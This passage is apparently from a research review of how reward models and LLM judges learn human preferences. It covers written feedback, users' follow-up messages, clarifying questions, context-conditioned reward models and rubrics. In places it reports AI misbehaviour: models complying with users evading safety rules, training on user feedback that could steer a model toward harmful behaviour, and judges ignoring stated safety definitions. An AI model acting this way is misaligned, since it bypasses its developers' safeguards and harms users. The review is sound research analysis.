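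Rating each quality separately means asking people several questions about each answer instead of one, and the developer has to choose the qualities in advance. Wang and colleagues add that ratings are often too coarse to act on, since nobody can tell from a low mark for correctness where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. They cite earlier experiments in which written feedback helped models more than a rating did on mathematics, constrained writing and reducing toxicity. That feedback came from comparing the output with a known correct answer, which nobody has for most chat requests.

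Marking the passage at fault does locate the mistake. The closest recent measurement uses an AI critic rather than human annotators. In Kara and Ersoy (2026), *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question, while the teacher also gets feedback on the student's previous attempt. Training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Feedback matched to individual steps of the reasoning beat a simple right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, and beat giving the teacher a reference solution by 5.27. Kara and Ersoy attribute the gain to the step-by-step feedback changing the probabilities only where the reasoning failed.

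Missing context is harder to mark than a reasoning error. Every sentence in answer A is true, but it leaves out something that matters for a person with hypertension, so a rater has no passage to highlight.

### Written comments and edited answers

In a written comment, a person can describe what an answer left out. For HelpSteer3, more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of two to ten sentences on answers to real users' requests, starting each with how helpful the answer was. Three to five people commented on each of about 82,000 answers. A separate group then rewrote some of the answers to address the comments, producing about 14,500 edited answers. This is expensive compared with collecting clicks, because comments could run to 250 words, the technical tasks required people with relevant qualifications, and every edit needed a second person.

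The project's quality control probably removed some of the context in the comments. Wang and colleagues kept only the work of the three annotators whose helpfulness judgements agreed most, and dropped the answer if even those three disagreed widely. They had read early examples and concluded that outliers were usually mistaken. Many surely were, but if four annotators called answer A perfectly helpful and a fifth marked it down for ignoring blood pressure, the filter would remove the fifth annotator's comment too.

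Edits raised a similar difficulty because, early on, many editors changed whatever they thought needed changing instead of following the comments. Wang and colleagues had these tasks redone and kept the original edits as bad examples. Doing so makes sense for teaching a model to follow comments, but an editor's own changes are also evidence of what that person wanted.

The comments and edits were used to train two models, one that comments on a draft and another that rewrites it. The first version of the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, probably because most of a human edit repeats the original text. Reinforcement learning fixed this, using a reward model that scored good edits above bad or missing ones. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, adding the two models raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0.

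Wang and colleagues also trained an editor without the comments to measure how much they contributed. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, against 86.4 for an equivalent editor with comments. These scores have margins of about 1.5 points either way, so comments probably help on hard requests, but this isn't certain. On the easier requests of AlpacaEval, the editor without comments did better (67.4 against 64.4). In a small human test of the full system, which generates many drafts and comments, judges preferred the new answer for 16 requests and the original for 7, and rated the two about equal for 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

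These tests measured general quality, and none varied who was asking. Wang and colleagues suggest a use for context but did not test it. A user could read several machine-written comments on a draft, pick the one that matches their needs, and have the editing model apply it. Someone with hypertension would then only have to recognise the comment about blood pressure.

People don't always know why they chose an answer, so their written reasons can be wrong, and better instructions may not fix this. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, annotators' explanations of choices they had not made matched genuine ones in length and writing time, so a developer can't screen out invented reasons by looking for signs of low effort. LLM judges are not a dependable substitute. When DeepSeek-R1 had recorded its choice but not its reasoning, it accepted 51.7% of false statements about which answer it had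 chosen. Edits rely less on self-knowledge because they record what the person wanted the answer to become.

### What users type next

Users of a released assistant comment on its answers without being asked. A person who gets answer A might reply, "But I have high blood pressure." Unlike a hired annotator, this person knows what they need, and the developer pays nothing to collect the message.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request, a complaint or a correction. The feedback was hard to detect automatically, as GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of those it flagged contained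 none.

Praise was rarer, and in LMSYS the requests that led to it were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and thanked it when it complied. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce some of this compliance.

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, either from the request alone or after also reading the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers. The table shows the results for WildChat conversations.

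| Model and benchmark | Answers written from the request alone | Answers written using the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions of MT-Bench but worsened them on the longer, more detailed requests of WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on wishes the user had not yet expressed may teach a model to follow clear instructions less closely. For example, if a user who asks the coffee question mentions high blood pressure only in the second message, training on the improved answer could teach the model to give the warning to everyone who sends the first message.

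In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to use. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions and asked models to improve the answers. Gemini-3-Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided and 95.6% after reading a message explaining how to fix them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gained more than 30 percentage points. With real complaints, the larger model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. An LLM judge often missed the improvement. In real cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

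The planted errors are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what a correct repair looked like. For the real conversations, "fixed" means that another model judged that the answer addressed the complaint, which favours a writer who has read the complaint. Human checks agreed only weakly with that model's judgments (kappa = 0.24). The judge that compared the two versions was given only the original request, so some of its errors may come from missing context. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time without the complaint in its input and 48% of the time with it.

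Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that would not apply to every user with the same question. For example, one user had asked for a pasta recipe and later asked for it to be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter. Training on all of the feedback will give some people vegan recipes they didn't want, but discarding what the filter removes loses much of the context that makes follow-up messages valuable.

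Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewriting and learn directly from the follow-up, using the same student-and-teacher idea as Kara and Ersoy. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer, $y_{<i}$ the text before it, and $o$ the user's next message. The training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

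A word's value is positive if knowing the user's follow-up makes the model more likely to write that word, and negative if it makes the word less likely. In one example, a user asks for "YES or NO" only, gets a full sentence, and complains. The words after "YES" get negative values, so training makes the model less likely to write them. If the user changes the subject instead, the values stay near zero and training barely changes the model.

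Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback raised its score on AlpacaEval from 49.3 to 51.9 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.9 to 85.0. Training on randomly selected conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding.

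The method does not determine whose future answers should change. When a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, training makes the model more formal in later work emails. That suits this user, but if millions of people share the model, it would also become more formal for those who like a casual tone. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a way to combine a user's follow-up messages with their long-term history, and reports clear improvements when it measures results for individual users. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method cannot distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

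### Asking before answering

An assistant that asks a clarifying question can get the context it needs before answering, without a user first having to object to a bad answer. Standard training discourages such questions, as LLM judges do, because they help only after the user replies. For example, an annotator might compare answer A, which serves 70% of askers well, with the question "Do you have high blood pressure?" The question would lead to the right answer for everyone, but the annotator judges it before anyone has replied.

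Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, label replies by what happens later in the conversation. They used short factual questions for which annotators had accepted different answers, often because they had read the question differently. Each accepted answer stands for one simulated user. If the model asks a clarifying question, every simulated user replies to it, and the model answers each of them. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer, and it wins ties so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly.

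The table uses F1 scores to compare this method with preferences from an ordinary reward model. F1 rises when a system finds more of the expected answers and falls when it gives more wrong ones.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, plus ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
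| Always asks, plus labels from later turns | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| Decides whether to ask, labels from later turns | 24.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |

Labels from later turns led to scores about 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary reward model did. Some of the gain over answering directly may be artificial, because the program that plays the user knows the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained it word for word, but a reply could still hint at it. Hints would help explain why asking raised scores even on questions with only one accepted answer.

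Deciding when to ask was much harder. The models in the bottom row asked about 60% of the time and lost most of the benefit. The Llama-2 version's decisions about when to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the approach to longer tasks. They score a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the value of the results. The value of a conversation is roughly

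$$R = S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J$$

where $S$ measures success at the user's task, $n$ is the amount of text in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J$ is an LLM judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was.

In one case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks what the user needs. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. When the replies were scored immediately for correctness, both got zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Looking two or three exchanges ahead gave the question a much higher score, because the user's answer led to a correct function.

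CollabLLM, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, did better with simulated users than the original model did when told to ask questions. Its pass rate on coding tasks was 13.0% against 11.0%, and its accuracy on mathematics was 16.5% against 12.5%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the version that had only been told to ask questions, partly because many of its questions were unnecessary.

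CollabLLM also produced needless questions. On a separate test, it responded with a clarifying question to 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also to 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information. The study required at least eight exchanges, so it could not measure how many people would have given up.

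### Users who feel understood check less

Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of whether questions help. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, each with a list of firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met the requirements and two that each broke one of them. In the lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would arrive a week too late.

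People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied than the other group. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendations, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39%. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the recommendations they received matched their stated preferences, while the other group's matched only by luck. But the questions also seem to have drawn attention away from errors in the topics they covered. Participants correctly described the fault in 23% of cases when it concerned something the assistant had asked about, and in 37% when it did not.

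An assistant could therefore ask about blood pressure, give a wrong answer about coffee, and face less scrutiny than if it had asked nothing. Zheng and colleagues propose judging such assistants partly by how well users keep checking the answers.

### Practice on simulated users

Real people are too slow and costly to reply to every trial question during training, so both Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used language models to play the users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how 451 people and 31 simulated users behaved when carrying out tasks with an assistant. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed little frustration or ambiguity. As a result, assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in the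 United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated assistants' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Simulated users can still be good enough to train on. CollabLLM's gains carried over to real writers, and *UserRL* (2025) reports that its models transferred to real users in some evaluations. Relying on simulated users is riskiest when they are also used to test the model, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where every simulated user knows which answer they want. A real person may not know whether they have high blood pressure, so even a well-chosen question may not get the missing context from them.

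## Telling the reward model the context

Sometimes the missing fact is available, for example because a user has answered a clarifying question or the company running the assistant knows that it serves patients at a heart clinic. A developer can then pass the fact to the reward model. A context-conditioned reward model receives a description $z$ of the context along with the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and returns a score $r(x,z,y)$ instead of $r(x,y)$. The description might be a sentence about the user, an account of the situation, or the criteria to apply. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early industrial use. InternLM2's developers gave one reward model different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for different kinds of preference, instead of training a separate model for each.

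Pitis and colleagues made this a general procedure of first settling the context and then judging the answers given that context. Their analysis separates errors in the first step from errors in the second.

### How the error divides

Let $\Delta_c$ be the true utility gap between two answers in the user's actual context $c$. The reward model predicts a gap of $\hat\Delta_c$ when it receives the right context and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ when it receives a guess $\hat c$. In use it has only the guess, so we want to know how far $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ is from $\Delta_c$. Adding and subtracting $\hat\Delta_c$ gives

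$$\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c} = \big(\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big) + \big(\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big)$$

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \le \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the context is correct. The second is the change in the prediction caused by using the wrong context.

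Suppose someone with hypertension asks whether coffee is good for you, and answer B, which warns about blood pressure, is better for them than answer A by 2 points. The reward model predicts that B is better by 1.5 if it is given the condition, but that A is better by 1 if it scores the answers for a healthy person. In the second case its error is 3, of which 2.5 comes from the wrong context and 0.5 from misjudging the answers for people with hypertension. Correcting the context would reduce the error to 0.5 and make the model score B higher. Improving the model's scores for people with hypertension would not help this user while it still scored the answers for a healthy person.

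The two parts do not always add up to the total error. If the model predicted 3 in the right context and 1 in the wrong one, the parts would be 1 and 2, but the total error would be only 1 because the mistakes partly cancel.

Developers can often only estimate how likely each context is. Pitis and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case, in which each error in a context's probability is weighted by the gap the model predicts there. In the earlier coffee example, B is worse than A by 1 for the 70% of askers without hypertension and better by 10 for the other 30%, so it is better by 2.3 on average. A model that predicts both gaps exactly but estimates that only 5% of askers have hypertension predicts an average of −0.45 and ranks A higher. Underestimating the share of askers with hypertension, for whom the gap is large, accounts for 2.5 of the model's total error of 2.75.

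These bounds are simple arithmetic and do not guarantee that either part will be small. That depends largely on the description. Pitis and colleagues note that a "context" stating which answer is preferred would make the second step trivial, but finding that context would be as hard as the original problem. They conjecture that the difficulty shifts gradually from the second step to the first as descriptions become more specific. The procedure is most attractive if one modest description, such as a user profile, can settle many comparisons.

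### Pairs that reverse

Supplying context helps only if the reward model uses it, and existing benchmarks could not reliably show whether it did. On Preference Bench, which supplies criteria with every comparison, one model scored 95.0% without the criteria and 95.1% with them. Pitis and colleagues therefore built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets entirely from reversal pairs.

In one pair, a user wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer discusses vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second discusses sales and supply chains. In one context, the user wants verified nutritional facts and history, which favours the first answer, and in the other, the user wants the economic impact on the food industry, which favours the second. The dataset also expresses each context as a scenario, with one student finishing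 a project for a nutrition class and another preparing for a business studies competition.

A scorer that ignores the context gives each answer the same score in both versions, so it picks the same answer twice. Ties aside, it gets exactly one version right. It therefore scores 50% on individual items and never gets a complete pair right, however good it is at recognising well-written essays.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items, which number more than 20,000 and include 1,000 pairs for testing. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The table gives several models' accuracy in the original 2024 experiments.

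| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 0.523 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 0.516 | 0.925 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.901 | 0.748 |
| Mistral reward model fine-tuned on RPR, 7B | 0.511 | 0.985 | 0.962 |

The ranking of models is out of date, but the difference between the last two columns is still informative. A criterion names the features that the better answer should have, while a scenario requires the judge to infer them, for example that a business competition calls for economics. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.748 on scenarios is weaker than it looks, because a judge that ignored the context would score 0.5. If GPT-4 Turbo never got both versions of a pair wrong, it got both right for only about half of the pairs.

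Fine-tuning almost closed the gap between criteria and scenarios. Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test items, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with its style. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of whether the skill transfers because other researchers created it. Fine-tuning raised the Mistral model's accuracy on that benchmark from 0.679 to 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GPT-4 Turbo.

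Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts unlike anything in the training data. They took ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to rate poor responses higher because the user was looking for bad examples. A model that fully followed the instruction would reverse its usual choices. UltraRM's agreement with the human votes changed little, from 77.1% without the instruction to 71.9% with it, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. The fine-tuned model had near-perfect accuracy on RPR, but it followed this instruction only partly. Its agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, whereas a full reversal would have taken it to 22.8%.

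A second instruction told the judge that the conversation was a game of nonsense and that ratings should be random, so ideal agreement with the human votes was 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49.8% and the fine-tuned model 53.5%, but UltraRM stayed at 71.8%. This result is harder to interpret because the instruction also called for nonsensical responses, so a judge could reasonably favour the sillier answer.

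To test whether one description could serve many prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo invent five user profiles and label the RPR test items as each of these people would. The fine-tuned model matched 52.8% of the labels without a profile, 80.3% with one, and 76.2% when GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from 32 of the imaginary user's choices. A profile helped less than a criterion written for the specific request, which is consistent with the conjecture about specificity. The labels are GPT-4 Turbo's guesses about what such people would want, and GPT-4 Turbo reproduced only 73.8% of them when it scored the answers using the profiles.

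Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single-turn conversations. RPR also cannot test whether a model applies context where it is irrelevant, because every context in it is supposed to decide the choice. A model that always favours the answer most similar to the context would score well.

### Following a stated principle

Developers would gain more from a reward model that could apply any rule they wrote, including rules unlike those it was trained on. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this a principle-following reward model in *RewardAnything*. A customer service company could instruct it to favour brevity and a research company could instruct it to favour detail, without either collecting new comparisons.

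Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained on 150 of them and tested on the other 50. Their model, built on Qwen3-8B, receives a principle, a prompt and several answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for matching a reference ranking, and penalises it more for misordering answers of very different quality than for misordering similar ones. Ordinary supervised training on the same data reduced accuracy from the original Qwen3-8B's 71.3% to 62.3%. They suggest that the model had memorised the examples instead of learning how to apply principles.

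On their test, RABench, the finished model ranked 81.9% of answer pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, and three conventional reward models, which output a score with no written reasoning, scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. Without the reasoning step, the new model's accuracy fell to 73.9%, so writing out how a principle applies seems to help.

A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4% on RABench. A reward model could not score that high on reversal pairs without seeing the principles. In RABench, ten language models of varying ability all tried to follow the same principle, so the strongest model's answer probably deserves to win under many principles. Much of the benchmark therefore measures the ability to recognise good answers, and only the improvement from about 67% to 82% is clear evidence of following principles. The comparison with GPT-4.1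 is also not quite fair, because GPT-4.1 was one of four models whose consensus set the reference rankings, and RewardAnything trained on rankings produced in a similar way. People checked the test rankings by judging whether each proposed ranking was valid, but they did not write their own.

An explicit principle can also counter a preference for surface features. On the hard part of RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues told their model to put factual accuracy above length and presentation. It scored 84.4%, while conventional reward models scored 35.3% to 56.1%. Even without the special training, the original Qwen3-8B, which also reasons before judging, scored 74.4%. The best version of RM-R1, a separate family of reward models that reason first, scored 76.7%. Much of the advantage over conventional models seems to come from reasoning, and the special training seems to add about 10 points.

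Extra text can raise accuracy even when it contains no context. In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) trained a conventional reward model with each prompt preceded by a general instruction to evaluate the response, which included no facts about the user or the situation. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 73.0% on one dataset and from 67.2% to 69.2% on another. Xue attributes the gain to the instruction having specified the task, which the underlying language model would otherwise have had to learn from the comparisons alone. A researcher who adds a user description and sees accuracy rise therefore needs to rule out this simpler effect. Reversal pairs rule it out because a general improvement in judging cannot make the model choose A in one context and B in the other.

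### Judging answers against documents

Many companies use assistants that must answer from supplied text, such as search results, a contract or the minutes of a meeting. The better answer then depends on what the text contains and on which qualities the company puts first. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, created ContextualJudgeBench to test LLM judges in this setting, with 2,000 pairs of answers and a fixed order of criteria:

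1. If one answer declines to respond, the judge checks whether the text really lacks the information.
2. If both respond, the answer with better support in the text wins.
3. If both are equally well supported, the more complete answer wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise answer wins.

The order determines which answer is better when separate ratings conflict. A thorough answer with an invented detail, even if it would score higher on completeness, ranks below a shorter one that stays within the text.

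Each model judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It was right at least once on 68.3% of pairs, so about 62% of its individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. When the text contained the answer and one response wrongly declined to give it, o1 picked the better response 96.0% of the time. When declining was correct, it did so only 48.4% of the time. When the only relevant difference between two answers was conciseness, it scored 15.3%, worse than guessing. Judges tended to prefer whichever response was longer or offered something concrete.

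Xu and colleagues gave judges only the criterion that decided each pair, without the rest of the order, to test whether this would remove these errors. Accuracy improved only slightly, mostly on conciseness and justified refusals. In terms of the bound, most of the error remained when the criteria were correct, so clearer instructions could not remove it. According to GPT-4o's reading of their explanations, six judges often reached the right verdict using the wrong criterion. Counting only correct verdicts based on the right criterion reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

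Training a model to reason helped a little. Training Llama-3.3-70B on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised its score from 47.0% to 51.4%. Taking a majority vote among three judges, or among ten attempts by the same judge, made little difference. Judges did worse as the supplied text got longer.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most open-weight and specialist reward models still did only marginally better on the same benchmark than the 50% expected from guessing on single verdicts. Many of them favoured shorter answers, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues had found. This helped them on conciseness but hurt them on completeness. The measurement may explain part of the reversal, because the test scored the open-weight models by the log-probability they gave to a whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer unless it is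 corrected for length. Like the earlier judges, the models often preferred an attempted answer to a justified refusal. Fine-tuning on legal comparisons and others from ContextualJudgeBench improved results in most categories, so at least some of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training.

### When the context conflicts with the judge's training

A judge may understand a stated criterion and still apply another one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, new definitions of an unsafe request. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On a multilingual dataset, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about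 5%.

When scored against the original definition, the judges were just as accurate without being given any definition. This suggests that they were relying on a standard learned in training, and that the written definition seemed to work only because it agreed with that standard. A developer who tests a judge only on criteria that match its training would miss the problem.

Most of the judges correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they were not simply bad at following instructions. The researchers then kept the altered safety rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. Developers may therefore get a more faithful evaluation by describing the required distinction in neutral terms.

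Safety is probably an extreme case, because developers train models to resist attempts to redefine harm. A judge should be less likely to resist an instruction that the reader wants a short answer. But the same conflict could arise over a word like "helpful" if a company uses it differently from most of the judge's training data.

Other 2026 tests suggest that a judge's overall accuracy can hide weaknesses. *RMGAP* (2026) measures whether reward models adapt to different preferences stated in the prompt, and whether their choices stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Conventional reward models tended to balance accuracy and consistency better than models that write out a judgement, which more often gained one at the expense of the other. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately on eight conditions, such as noticing omissions and ignoring the order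 of the answers, and finds narrow weaknesses in judges with high overall accuracy. A developer who wants answer A marked down for leaving out blood pressure should therefore check how well the judge notices omissions.

A reward model can also use the context it is given but miss the relevant part. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), reward models received examples of a user's past choices. The examples improved accuracy in training, but switching which answer the user had preferred in each example seldom changed the models' predictions. The models seem to have relied on cues such as what the user had asked about, rather than on what the user liked.

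### Where the right context comes from

Even a reward model that applies every description of the context correctly needs the description to be true. Pitis and colleagues found that, without context, their fine-tuned model agreed with the human votes in the Chatbot Arena comparisons 77.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, and to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen.

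The last figure is inflated, because a context written after seeing the choice can hint at it, and no developer would have that information when the model is in use. Even so, guessing a plausible context helped the fine-tuned model very little. GPT-4 Turbo improved more, from 72.0% to 77.1%, but still scored slightly below the fine-tuned model without context. For the coffee question, a language model could guess that hypertension might matter, but not whether this asker has it.

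Developers are better placed to describe the purpose of their product. For RewardBench, Pitis and colleagues wrote one context for each category of request, much as a company writes a system prompt. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%. Such a description takes little effort to write and applies to every conversation. Its wording can matter, since Yu and colleagues found that principles worked better when they included clear priorities and structured rules. But a description of the product doesn't cover how individual users differ.

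To account for individual differences, Pitis and colleagues propose that annotators spend some of their time recording context instead of casting more votes. A second model could learn from these records to infer the context of new prompts. They suspect this would need less data, because a prompt should have fewer relevant contexts than possible answers. Their profile experiments offer some support, but the researchers did not collect such annotations from people. Context can also come from writing several criteria for each request or inferring preferences from a user's history, though either method can get the context wrong.

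A wrong context does more damage to a reward model that responds strongly to context. The second part of the bound measures how much the prediction changes between the right context and the wrong one, and it is always zero for a model that ignores context. Training on reversal pairs deliberately increases this sensitivity, which is an improvement when the context is reliable. When the context is uncertain, a developer would do better to average the scores over several possible contexts, or have the assistant ask for clarification, than to commit to the most likely one.

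### Side effects of naming a setting

Describing a setting may also change judgements that shouldn't depend on it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50 that included averted deaths, sums of money, rescued animals and the continued operation of an AI system. It posed each choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

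The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two settings. The rate at which each model would trade one outcome for another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three.

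Random variation doesn't explain these changes well. In a companion experiment on how models rank countries, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B, while rewording the question did so in 10%. The cause is uncertain, because a model writing a school essay may choose what it expects such an essay to argue. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences, and they did not test reward models. If reward models behave similarly, a note that an answer is for a school essay could change how much a health risk affects the score, when the developer meant only to change the expected tone.

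*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested more directly whether models adapt when they should and hold steady when they shouldn't. It compared professional rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, a doctor may in rare cases withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes honesty first to the court. The 12 models tested recommended appropriate actions 95.9% of the time on average, but they cited the correct professional rule only 25.6% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the model.

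The researchers then changed details that did not affect which rule applied. Naming the profession explicitly or changing the model's role from decision-maker to adviser had little effect. Raising or lowering the stakes shifted behaviour by 10.3 points on average, even though the change crossed no threshold in the professional rules. The three LLM judges were also among the 12 models tested, which may have somewhat inflated the high overall figure, although they did not know which model had written each response.

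Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's design would also suit reward models because, unlike RPR, it includes cases where an added detail should not change the choice.

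## Writing criteria for each request

A developer can give a reward model one sentence about what to favour, such as brevity, but a good answer usually has to do several things at once. A rubric, which some researchers call a checklist, is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for scoring answers to one request. Anyone who writes a rubric has to decide how answers should handle context. For "Is coffee good for you?", the writer must decide whether a good answer mentions blood pressure, and whether the assistant should ask about it.

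### From a list to a reward

A person or a language model drafts the criteria, phrases each one so that a judge can answer yes or no, and gives each a weight. An LLM judge then reads an answer and marks every criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks into a single reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short lists of criteria.

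The table shows an invented rubric applied to answer A (coffee's general benefits), answer B (the blood pressure warning), and a new answer that includes the benefits followed by a question about whether the user has any health conditions.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | Benefits, then a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes coffee's main benefits | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Warns that coffee can raise blood pressure | 2 | no | yes | no |
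| Asks about health conditions that could change the answer | 4 | no | no | yes |
| Makes no false health claims | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

During training, the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The average here is 0.56, so only the answer with the question becomes more likely. Without the third criterion, that answer would tie with A at 0.75, and training would not favor asking.

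A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious fault by meeting other criteria. If the third answer included a false health claim, it would still score 0.67 and beat the accurate answer A. Gunjal and colleagues tested instead having the judge read all the criteria and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, and they describe the weighted sum as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

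### Do rubrics train better assistants?

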